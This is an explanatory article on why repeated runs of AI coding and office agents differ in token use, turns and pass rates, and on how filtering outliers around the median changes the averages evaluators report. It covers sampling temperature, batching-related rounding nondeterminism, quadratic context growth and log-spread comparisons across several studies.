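# Variation between repeated runs of AI agents, and filtering outliers around the median before averaging

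## What an agent run produces and what gets averaged

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or editing files. Agents rarely do the same thing twice, even with the same task, instructions and starting files. An agent may finish in fifteen steps on the first attempt and forty on the second, and the second may cost several times as much. People who evaluate agents therefore repeat each task and report an average over the attempts. Some first discard the attempts that lie far from the median, which changes the average by an amount that depends on how uneven the attempts were.

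### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the model from the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that prepares the model's input, carries out its requests and returns the results. An evaluation of "an agent" tests the two together, so the same model in a different harness counts as a different agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses. A tool is any function the harness can run at the model's request, such as a shell command or a file search.

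*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when a response contains no tool call.

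A turn is one model response together with the tool result that follows it. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in one file. In turn 1, the model runs the test suite and gets three failures. In turn 2, it opens the source file and the test file. In turn 3, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. In turn 4, it reports the fix in a sentence of text. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls. Bolin uses "turn" differently, for everything from the user's message to the final answer, so this example would count as one turn instead of four.

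A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task (many sources say "trial" or "rollout"), and its trajectory is the full sequence of model responses and tool results. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Evaluators grade the outcome and count things in the trajectory, most commonly tokens.

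### Input, output and cached tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, about 3.5 English characters for Claude according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include its reasoning and the text of its tool calls. A run's token count is the sum of both over every call to the model. Each call normally includes the whole conversation so far, so a file that the agent opens in turn 3 counts again in every later turn.

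Input grows faster than the number of turns because the model rereads the whole conversation on each turn. Suppose the opening prompt holds P tokens and every turn adds d more. The model then reads P + (k − 1)d tokens on turn k, and T × P + d × T(T − 1)/2 tokens over a run of T turns. With P at 10,000 and d at 2,000, it reads 580,000 tokens in a run of 20 turns and 1,960,000 in a run of 40, so doubling the turns multiplies the input by about 3.4. Real runs are less regular, since one verbose test log can add more tokens than ten short commands, and harnesses replace old history with a summary when the conversation nears the model's limit.

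*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, and found that input tokens drove the cost far more than output tokens. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed a coding harness through 35 successive releases and found a correlation of 0.941 between token use and the number of turns. That figure compares releases, not repeated runs of one task, but the mechanism behind it is that the agent re-sends its history, which happens in every run.

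Providers store the work of processing a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with the same text. Tokens served this way are called cached tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million ordinary input tokens, $10 per million tokens written to the short-lived cache and $0.20 per million read back from it. If a run reads 2 million tokens, 1.9 million of them from the cache and the rest newly written to it, its input costs $1.38, compared with $16 without caching. *FlowPlan* (2026), writing about coding agents, notes that caching can reduce the monetary cost but not the number of tokens processed.

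So two runs can rank differently by tokens than by dollars. By default, a cache entry lasts five minutes from the start of the request that last used it, and a run that waits longer than that on a slow build is charged again for text that a faster run reads at a discount. In Anthropic's usage records, "input_tokens" covers only the tokens that were neither read from the cache nor written to it, so an evaluator who wants the full input has to add the cache reads and cache writes.

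### Temperature

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs the model draws one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them to sum to one, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Raising it to 2 gives roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

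Evaluators cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5 can do the same. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature setting.

### Four ways to describe a handful of runs

Suppose three runs of one task use 1, 2 and 4 million tokens. The mean is their sum divided by three, or 2.33 million. The median is the middle value, 2 million. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is 1.53 million. It is calculated by squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root.

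For costs that differ by multiples, the log-spread, s, is a more convenient measure. It is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the values. The logarithms of 1, 2 and 4 are 0, 0.69 and 1.39, and their standard deviation is 0.69. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power s converts the log-spread back into a factor, in this case 2, which matches the doubling from each run to the next. A log-spread of 0.2 corresponds to a factor of about 1.22, and one of 0.5 to about 1.65.

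| Three runs (million tokens) | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Log-spread s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 | 2 | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| 10, 20, 40 | 23.3 | 20 | 15.3 | 0.69 |
| 1, 2, 12 | 5 | 2 | 6.08 | 1.28 |

Making every run ten times larger multiplies the standard deviation by ten but does not change the log-spread, so the log-spread allows a fair comparison between small tasks and large ones. Changing the largest run from 4 million to 12 million more than doubles the mean but does not change the median.

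### Why pass rates and token counts average differently

Evaluators most often report the pass rate. The UK's AI Security Institute counts average pass rates among the key statistics from its pre-release model tests. The pass rate is usually the share of runs that succeed, but some studies score each run by the share of a task's tests that its final code passes, then average those scores. Either way, each run contributes a number between 0 and 1, so one run in a set of ten can change the average by at most 0.1.

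An agent needs some minimum number of tokens to do a task, but neither its token count nor the length of its trajectory has a natural upper limit. Anthropic notes that without limits, the Claude Code loop runs until the model finishes by itself. A user can cap the turns or the spending, but the maximum then depends on where the user set the cap. If nine runs use 2 million tokens each and a tenth uses 20 million, the mean is 3.8 million, nearly double what each of the nine used, and the tenth run accounts for more than half of the total. An evaluator will be tempted to leave that run out.

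### A study that left them out

Trivedi and Schmitt faced this problem at some scale in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (May 2026), which tested whether an agent uses fewer tokens when the code is clean. Both work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, a program that checks source code against a set of rules without running it. They found that cleaner code cut token use by 7 to 8% and left the pass rate almost unchanged.

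The comparison needed pairs of codebases that behave alike but differ in tidiness. Such pairs do not occur naturally, so agents built them. They degraded clean code in three private SonarSource codebases and repaired code with many rule violations in three public ones. Both versions of each codebase had to pass the same test suite, or suites that differed slightly to allow for the restructuring. The two versions of Genie, an open-source system for launching computing jobs, each have somewhat under 120,000 lines of code, but SonarQube finds 152 issues in the cleaner one and 1,262 in the messier one.

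The study uses 33 tasks across the six pairs. In one, the agent must label each failed job launch in Genie with the stage at which it failed. The task descriptions name no files or functions, so the agent has to find the relevant code itself, and hidden tests then check the result from outside. Thirteen tasks take the agent through dense, complicated code, and fourteen require changes in several modules. The other six are controls, which are simple tasks in code that is the same in both versions.

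The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was also tried, but it passed too few tests for a clean comparison of costs. The agent attempted every task ten times on the cleaner side and ten times on the messier side, for 660 runs in all. Each run took place in an isolated container with limits on computing resources and time, and the containers within a pair differed only in the source code. The paper does not give the temperature.

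A cell is the set of all repeated runs of one task under one condition. Here the condition is the side of the pair, so the study has 66 cells of ten runs each. For every run Trivedi and Schmitt recorded ten metrics:

- pass rate, here the share of the task's hidden tests that the final code passes
- input tokens, output tokens and characters of reasoning
- conversation turns, and the turns and characters that precede the first edit
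- distinct files read, returns to files the agent had already read and edited, and lines edited

Only the pass rate has a fixed upper bound. The token counts include tokens used by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code can start during a run. The counts also combine cached and uncached tokens, because the state of the cache depends on factors unrelated to the code, such as elapsed time.

Before averaging, the paper drops every run more than 50% above or below the median of its cell's ten repetitions, which removes 9.7% of the runs. It then takes the mean of each metric in each cell, adds up the 33 means on each side and reports the percentage difference between the two totals (for the pass rate, the difference is in percentage points). Adding before comparing gives more weight to tasks with larger means. A task that averages 10 million tokens counts ten times as much as one that averages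 1 million, so an unusual run in a high-token cell can affect the headline figure with little dilution.

In one cell, ten runs with the same agent, instructions and code used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens. These were the runs on the cleaner side of a task concerning a list of organisations in CKAN, an open-source data catalogue. If the evaluator reports a single number for the cell, that number depends on how they summarise the runs. The 10.6 million run raises the mean but barely changes the median, and a filtered mean includes it only if it falls within the evaluator's chosen cutoff.

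## Why identical runs take different paths

The ten CKAN runs differ partly by design, because the software that runs the model picks tokens at random. Accidental differences also arise because servers round numbers differently from one request to the next and tools do not always return the same text. All these differences usually start tiny, but they grow because an agent builds each step on everything that came before it.

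### Random sampling

At any temperature above 0, the software draws each token using a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting value, called the seed, into a stream of random-looking numbers. Two runs with different seeds pick the same token only by chance. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two independent draws match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46.

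Often a single token has nearly all the probability, for example when the model is completing a half-written word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the probabilities that four models gave to their ten most likely tokens, and about 90% of these probabilities were below 0.1 for this reason. But runs can still diverge because each contains many tokens. Even if one token had a probability of 0.99 at every step, two runs would have only about a 14% chance of matching over 100 tokens.

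Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of 20 tokens. They also point out that, even with sampling, the same model, prompt and settings produce the same text if the random number generator starts in the same state and the arithmetic is identical. An evaluator who runs the model on their own computers can arrange most of these conditions, but one who rents access cannot control the arithmetic.

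### Rounding differences at temperature 0

Identical prompts often produce different text even at temperature 0, where there are no random draws. Anthropic warns users of its programming library about this.

Computers usually store non-integer numbers in a floating-point format that keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ returns 0, because the format has no room for the 0.1 beside so large a number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) returns 0.1. A language model adds up thousands of products to calculate the score of each candidate token, and adding them in a different order changes the last digits of the scores.

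Engineers commonly blamed the changing order on parallel hardware, since the many threads of a graphics processor (GPU) can finish in any sequence. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputed this in September 2025 on the company's blog, *Connectionism*. They argued that the calculation of token scores typically has no step whose result depends on which thread finishes first, so a server that processes exactly the same work twice gets the same numbers.

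The other work on the server changes from run to run. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together as a batch. The low-level GPU routines, called kernels, add numbers in an order suited to the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. An evaluator can send the same request twice and get different rounding because other users sent more requests the second time. Simon Willison, in the blog entry *11th September 2025* (2025), quotes the lab's conclusion that this affects nearly all language model servers, including those that use other kinds of processor.

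The lab tested the idea by sending one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct outputs, and the most common appeared only 78 times. According to *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all 1,000 outputs shared their first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued one way and eight another. The lab then switched to kernels that add in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 outputs were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in this test, which covered only one prompt and one model.

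A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when the two leading candidates nearly tie. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often this happens with a small Qwen model. Each piece of text was processed alone, then alone again as a control, then in a batch of 32. Processing the text alone a second time never changed the leading token, but batching changed it at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05.

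The number format also affects how many tokens batching changes. In a further test on the same model, batching changed 45 tokens with float16 and 320 with bfloat16. Both are 16-bit formats, but bfloat16, which is common in deployed models, keeps fewer digits. Batching changed no tokens with the 32-bit format float32, but float32 needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

The bfloat16 result is a rate of about one change per 100 tokens. If these changes occurred independently, half of all outputs would contain one within the first 70 tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also trained a model to widen the gap between its top two candidates. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the share of answers that differed between single and batched processing from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

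A quick check can miss this problem. With texts of 512 tokens, the same researchers found no rounding differences at any batch size tested. With texts of 384 tokens, differences appeared at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 and 16, but not in batches of 32. An evaluator who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the server always produces the same results for the same input.

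Rounding also matters above temperature 0. Fu and colleagues repeated prompts 50 times on four types of processor and found that rounding noise noticeably shifted probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 but hardly moved those near 0 or 1. This follows from the formula that converts scores into probabilities. With two candidates, a small change δ in the gap between their scores moves a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025 and one of 0.99 by only 0.001. Because of these shifts, an evaluator who fixes the seed can still get different text.

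It is less clear whether larger batches increase variation. Fu and colleagues saw more variation as they raised the batch size from 2 to 16, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no change between 2 and 64. The two groups used different models and measures, and neither tested a commercial service.

### Tools, clocks and networks

An agent can also get different text back from the same tool call. Hydari and Iqbal note that live databases, web pages, files, clocks and human replies can change between runs. Timeouts and retries in the harness can add variation, and a provider can update the model or route requests to different machines. Setting a random seed doesn't control any of these changes. Evaluators can reduce this variation by giving the agent a frozen copy of its environment or replaying recorded tool outputs.

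Command output can differ between runs even in the isolated containers that Trivedi and Schmitt used, because many test programs print how long they took. The same command may report 3.21 seconds in one run and 3.24 in another. These digits become part of the model's input and slightly change the scores of the tokens that follow.

Timing can also change what happens in a run. Suppose a harness stops any command after two minutes. A build that takes 110 seconds on an idle machine may exceed the limit on a busy one, and the agent may then spend several turns on a fault that never arose in the run on the idle machine. A build also finishes sooner if its libraries are in a local cache than if it has to download them. If the download fails, the agent may retry, look for a substitute or give up, and the evaluator may have grounds to exclude the run.

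The prompt cache could subtly affect a run by changing how the server rounds numbers. A server that reads most of a prompt from the cache has fewer tokens to process at once, which can lead it to use different kernels that round differently. Hydari and Iqbal's tutorial classifies the sources of variation but does not measure them, so it does not establish which contribute most to the cost of real runs.

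### How one token changes a run

The harness appends every response and tool result to the next prompt, so a changed token stays in the history and affects every later turn. The practical effect may still be small. If the model writes "I'll check the tests" in one run and "Let me look at the tests" in another, then opens the same file in both, the runs have so far done the same work. The difference matters more when it changes what the agent does. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer support agent replying to the same message might ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another and recommend passing the case to a human in a third.

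Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded where runs diverge. They tested three models with downloadable weights on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (the same model with extra training on coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, both at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers suggest. Ten runs of each task in each of these twelve configurations produced 60,000 trajectories containing 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run.

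The trajectories diverged almost immediately after the shared prompt. In nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token for DeepSWE-preview was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 at temperature 1 and 32 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it, and even the later positions were within the first 1% of the trajectory.

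In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change Django, a Python web framework, so that a program could loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. They diverged at token 94, where the model began a sentence about searching for the `Paginator` class in the first run and about checking the Django source code in the second. With its first tool call, it searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second. In the first run, the model found the correct file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the second, it explored more of the code, found the right place and solved the task.

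In this example, a small difference in wording came before a large difference in behaviour, but that does not prove that token 94 decided the outcome. The first run still reached the correct file, and the model could have placed the method properly from there. Many later tokens also differed. To isolate the effect of token 94, a researcher would have to restart many runs from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

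Bjarnason and colleagues also argue that longer trajectories amplify variation. The feedback loop makes this plausible, but they infer it from how early the runs diverge and do not compare short tasks with long ones.

### What repetition did to pass rates

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated a pass rate for each of the ten passes through the benchmark. Within each configuration, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the mean pass rate ± the standard deviation across the ten passes.

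| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Pass rate at suggested temperature | Pass rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
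| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any row, and pass rates were still not repeatable. The standard deviation was higher in four rows, but an estimate from ten passes is typically off by about a quarter of its value, so the data do not show that temperature 0 makes pass rates less stable.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the ability the evaluator is trying to measure. DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 percentage points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's barely changed. An evaluator who uses temperature 0 for repeatability may test a much weaker agent than the one people use.

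Results vary much more between runs on a single task than they do in the average over 500 tasks, where lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts at a task averaged 52.9%, and the chance of five successes averaged 15.5%. So five attempts at the same task would include both a success and a failure about 37% of the time.

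Bjarnason and colleagues used the spread to calculate how many passes a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about n = 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² passes, where σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the true difference. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their data, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Developers often report gains of 2 or 3 points from a single pass, which is too little evidence by this calculation.

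### What "fixed temperature" means on newer models

Evaluators often state that they held the temperature fixed. With an older model, they may have chosen a value such as 0 and sent it with every request. With the newer Claude models, Anthropic chooses the temperature. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* tells developers coming from Sonnet 4.6 to remove the temperature setting, along with `top_p` and `top_k`, which exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. Sonnet 5.5 returns an error if a request includes any of them.

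Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. That can make some answers more likely, but the software still draws tokens at random. For these models, then, "fixed temperature" means only that every run used the provider's setting, which leaves the randomness in place.

OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, ignores a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error. An evaluator could therefore set the temperature to 0 and report that setting without knowing it had no effect.

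Developers can still set the effort level, which influences how much the model reasons. A model at low effort still samples its tokens, so this setting is not a substitute for temperature. With Anthropic's adaptive thinking, the model determines how much to reason on each turn, so the amount can vary between runs at the same effort level.

Default settings can also change between versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that does not specify an effort level runs at medium on Opus 5.5 but ran at high on Opus 5. An evaluator who compares the two without setting the level changes both the model and the effort. Setting the same level does not produce the same amount of reasoning on Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5.

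### Why tokens vary more than turns

All these causes can lead an agent to take more turns in one run than in another. The effect on the token count is larger, because the model rereads the history on every turn. As before, P is the number of tokens in the opening prompt and d the number that each turn adds. Over T turns, the model reads the prompt T times and reads 0 + 1 + … + (T − 1) additions of d tokens, so the total input is:

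PT + dT(T − 1)/2

If P is 10,000 and d is 2,000, a 30-turn run uses 1.17 million input tokens and a 45-turn run uses 2.43 million. The longer run has 50% more turns but uses 108% more input tokens.

This growth is quadratic, because the formula contains the square of T. Some papers call it exponential, but with exponential growth each extra turn would raise the total by the same percentage. Here, a 31st turn adds 70,000 tokens, or 6.0% of the total up to that point, while a 46th adds 100,000, or 4.1%. The number of possible token sequences, unlike the number of tokens read, does grow exponentially with length.

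The formula also links the log-spread of turns to the log-spread of input tokens. With P and d fixed, a 1% increase in turns raises input tokens by about 1.8% at around 30 turns, but only about 1.4% at around 5 turns, because the opening prompt still makes up most of the input. If runs in a cell average about 30 turns and have a log-spread of 0.3 for turns, their log-spread for input tokens will be roughly 0.53. A typical run then differs from the middle of the cell by a factor of about 1.35 in turns and 1.7 in tokens.

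That calculation assumes that every turn adds the same amount of text. The size and timing of tool outputs also vary, so two runs with the same number of turns can have very different costs. Suppose a test command returns a log of 20,000 tokens on turn 3 of a 30-turn run. The model reads the log on each of the 27 remaining turns, or 540,000 tokens in total. If the same log arrives on turn 28, the model reads it only twice, for 40,000 tokens.

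The model's reasoning can also add to the history. Claude Haiku 5.5 keeps its reasoning from earlier turns in the context and counts it as input, whereas Haiku 4.5 keeps only the latest turn's. Long reasoning early in a Haiku 5.5 run therefore adds input tokens to every later turn. Haiku 5.5 also splits the same text into about 30% more tokens. This raises the mean token count but leaves the log-spread unchanged if it affects all runs equally.

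Harnesses that summarise old history interrupt the quadratic growth, because each summary shrinks the context, which then grows again from a lower level. This can limit the cost of very long runs, but it also adds a source of variation, since the summary may omit a detail that the agent then has to look up again. Bjarnason and colleagues used only harnesses that keep the full history, so their experiment does not show which effect is larger.

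## How large the spread between runs is

Across a handful of runs of the same coding task, the highest token count is typically two to three times the lowest. The gap is smaller for short office and customer service tasks, and far larger for a few tasks. Researchers repeat their tasks different numbers of times, so their figures must be put on a common scale before they can be compared.

### Coding tasks

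The largest data set comes from Bai and colleagues, who ran each model four times on each problem, for 16,000 runs in total. All the runs used one harness, OpenHands, which kept the full history from turn to turn. When a model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average.

Two runs of the same problem differed by as much as a factor of 30 in total tokens. Bai and colleagues do not say whether both runs used the same model. Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, so part of the thirtyfold gap may come from a difference between models.

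Trivedi and Schmitt filter runs because token use varies between them "even at fixed temperature", and they cite this study as evidence. But Bai and colleagues do not give a temperature in the main text or appendices, so their figures show how much runs vary under unstated settings. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 for every model that allowed it, and still found high variance in token use and computation.

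Trivedi and Schmitt's data, with ten runs per cell, show a ratio of around 2.5 between the highest and lowest input token counts in a cell. The ratio was above 2 in roughly 72% of cells. The CKAN task described earlier had the widest spread, with a ratio of 7.6 on the cleaner side and 7.9 on the messier side, where runs ranged from 1.8 to 14.3 million tokens. Since two separate sets of ten runs both varied this much, the cause is probably something about the task rather than chance in one cell. These figures describe the runs before filtering, because keeping only runs within 50% of a cell's median would limit the ratio to 3.

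### What the expensive runs have in common

Bai and colleagues also ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the results. The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. When they ranked runs by output tokens instead, the success rate fell at the higher ranks. On average, then, the extra work in the most expensive runs did not lead to more success.

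The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and repeated edits of the same file. Bai and colleagues interpret this as inefficient searching that fills the agent's history with text it then has to reread. The association is partly expected, since a longer run has more chances to return to a file for any reason. The repetition may also be a result of a run going badly rather than the cause, since an agent whose first fix fails has good reason to open the file again.

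Models seem to use more tokens when they fail, though how many more depends on the model. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed another 100. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 0.5 million more tokens on the failed problems than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably detect when to stop. However, the failed problems may simply require more reading than the solved ones.

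### Converting a ratio into a log-spread

The ratios of 2 and 2.5 are not directly comparable, because a cell of ten runs has more chances to include an unusual one than a cell of four. The log-spread, s, removes this difference. The logarithm of the ratio equals the gap between the highest and lowest logarithms in the cell. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average size of that gap is s times a constant that depends only on the number of runs. The constant is the expected range of that many draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This gives:

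s ≈ ln(most expensive ÷ cheapest) ÷ expected range

For Bai and colleagues, s is 0.69 ÷ 2.06, or about 0.34. For Trivedi and Schmitt, it is 0.92 ÷ 3.08, or about 0.30, so their spread is slightly smaller even though their ratio is larger.

| Runs per cell | Expected range | Typical ratio if s = 0.3 | Typical ratio if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
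| 10 | 3.08 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

The conversion is approximate. Bai and colleagues averaged the ratios, and a few large ratios pull such an average up. Allowing for this lowers their figure to about 0.32 if every cell has the same spread, and further if the spread differs between cells. The method is also unreliable for a single cell, where an estimate from four runs is typically off by more than 40%. It is much more reliable for an average over many cells.

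A direct measurement gives nearly the same spread. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested whether the way a coding task is described affects its cost. It reports the geometric standard deviation of cost, e^s, where s is the log-spread, for repeated runs of the same task at the same effort level. The median was 1.34, or s = 0.29. Across description styles, the median ranged only from 1.29 to 1.40, so rewording the task did little to make its cost more predictable.

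Individual tasks can be far from these typical values. The cleaner CKAN cell converts to a log-spread of about 0.66, which is probably somewhat too high because the cell is one of the widest of 66, and chance likely contributed to that. But if every cell had a log-spread of 0.30, the widest of the 66 would have a ratio of only about 4.5. About 83% of cells would then have a ratio above 2, compared with the 72% that Trivedi and Schmitt found. Their data therefore include some tasks that are much steadier than average and some that are much less steady.

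Even a log-spread of 0.30 makes it hard to compare two conditions on a single task. With ten runs per condition, each mean has a standard error of about 10%, and the percentage difference between the two means has a standard error of about 14%. Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a difference of around 10% on one task may be noise.

### Other kinds of task

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies how well software can forecast an agent's token use. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 repeatedly on 48 tasks. Half were coding problems, and the rest were questions that required searching, specialist knowledge or reading long documents. They used two harnesses, and in each one they ran every search question 16 times and every other task eight times. They found a wide spread in all four groups and report that token use on one task can vary more than tenfold. A tenfold ratio over eight runs would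 mean a log-spread of 0.81, but "can vary" describes the tasks with the widest spread. The paper shows the distributions in a chart and gives no typical ratio.

Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent inspect each of these tasks in advance and estimate a range that should contain 90% of outcomes. The ranges contained only 52.7%, so the agent's estimates were a poor guide to the range of possible costs. Some ranges may have been too narrow and others centred on the wrong value.

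Rabanser and colleagues turned the spread into a score. For each resource, such as money, time or calls to the model, they divided the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, which nearly equals the log-spread when both are small. They then averaged the coefficients over the resources and raised e to the power of minus that average, so a score of 1 means that every run used the same amount of each resource.

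Princeton's dashboard for this work lists 13 agents on simulated airline customer service tasks. Their consistency scores range from 0.77 to 0.85, which convert to coefficients of variation from 0.26 down to 0.16. More accurate agents were not always more consistent. An agent that solved 50.0% of the tasks scored 0.83, while one that solved 67.7% scored 0.77. Rabanser and colleagues found more variation on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks involving web browsing and file handling. For most models, the variation was greater on the harder GAIA tasks.

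The spread was small in one computer-use study. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 desktop tasks at low reasoning effort. The mean time per task was 89.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds across runs. That standard deviation is for averages over all 50 tasks. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation for a single task is about √50 times larger, or 15 seconds. That is 17% of the mean, still well below the spread in the coding studies.

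The number of steps also varied little between runs. Tasks took 5.9 batches of actions on average, and the median task had a standard deviation of 0.55 batches across its five runs. The tasks were short, so the agent had few opportunities to take a different path. They were also mostly well within the model's ability, since 48 of the 50 received the same score every time.

The surrounding software also affected the spread. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay before each screenshot from seconds to milliseconds, the median standard deviation rose to 0.99 batches. The faster system sometimes captured the screen before the application had responded, so the agent had to request another screenshot.

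Agents can take different paths even on short tasks. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting. The temperature was 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input. The ten runs contained an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, depending on the model. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, pairs of runs averaged 0.87 for the tool sequence and 0.69 for the details passed to the tools, such as search terms. These averages fell to 0.79 and 0.52 for vague requests like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

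Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps. Most of the tasks needed only a few tool calls, so this is not very surprising. Many of the differences had little practical effect. Variation in the sequence of tools predicted whether a run succeeded, but variation in search terms and wording did not. The study did not measure tokens.

Repeated runs can vary in quality as well as cost. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), six combinations of agent and model each improved the same prediction program 52 times. The measure was AUC, which is 0.5 for a program that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every case correctly. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107. The averages of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095, so comparing a single run of each could easily rank them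 in the wrong order.

The studies that allow a conversion give these approximate log-spreads:

| Source | Tasks | Quantity | Log-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Coding | Token cost | 0.34 |
| Trivedi and Schmitt | Coding | Input tokens | 0.30 |
| *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* | Coding | Dollars | 0.29 |
| Princeton | Airline customer service | Average over several resources | 0.16 to 0.26 |
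| Aggarwal and colleagues | Desktop computer use | Time | 0.17 |

The last two rows would probably be higher for tokens alone, because rereading the history makes tokens vary more than steps do. The agreement among the three coding studies is more informative, because they all found values of about 0.3 despite using different tasks and designs.

### Why the distribution leans to the right

The model rereads its history on every call, so much of a run's token use comes from quantities that multiply each other. In the formula that Ouyang and colleagues use, adding g tokens to the history adds n × g tokens to the run's total over the next n calls. If g and n are both 20% larger than usual, this part of the total is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times its usual size.

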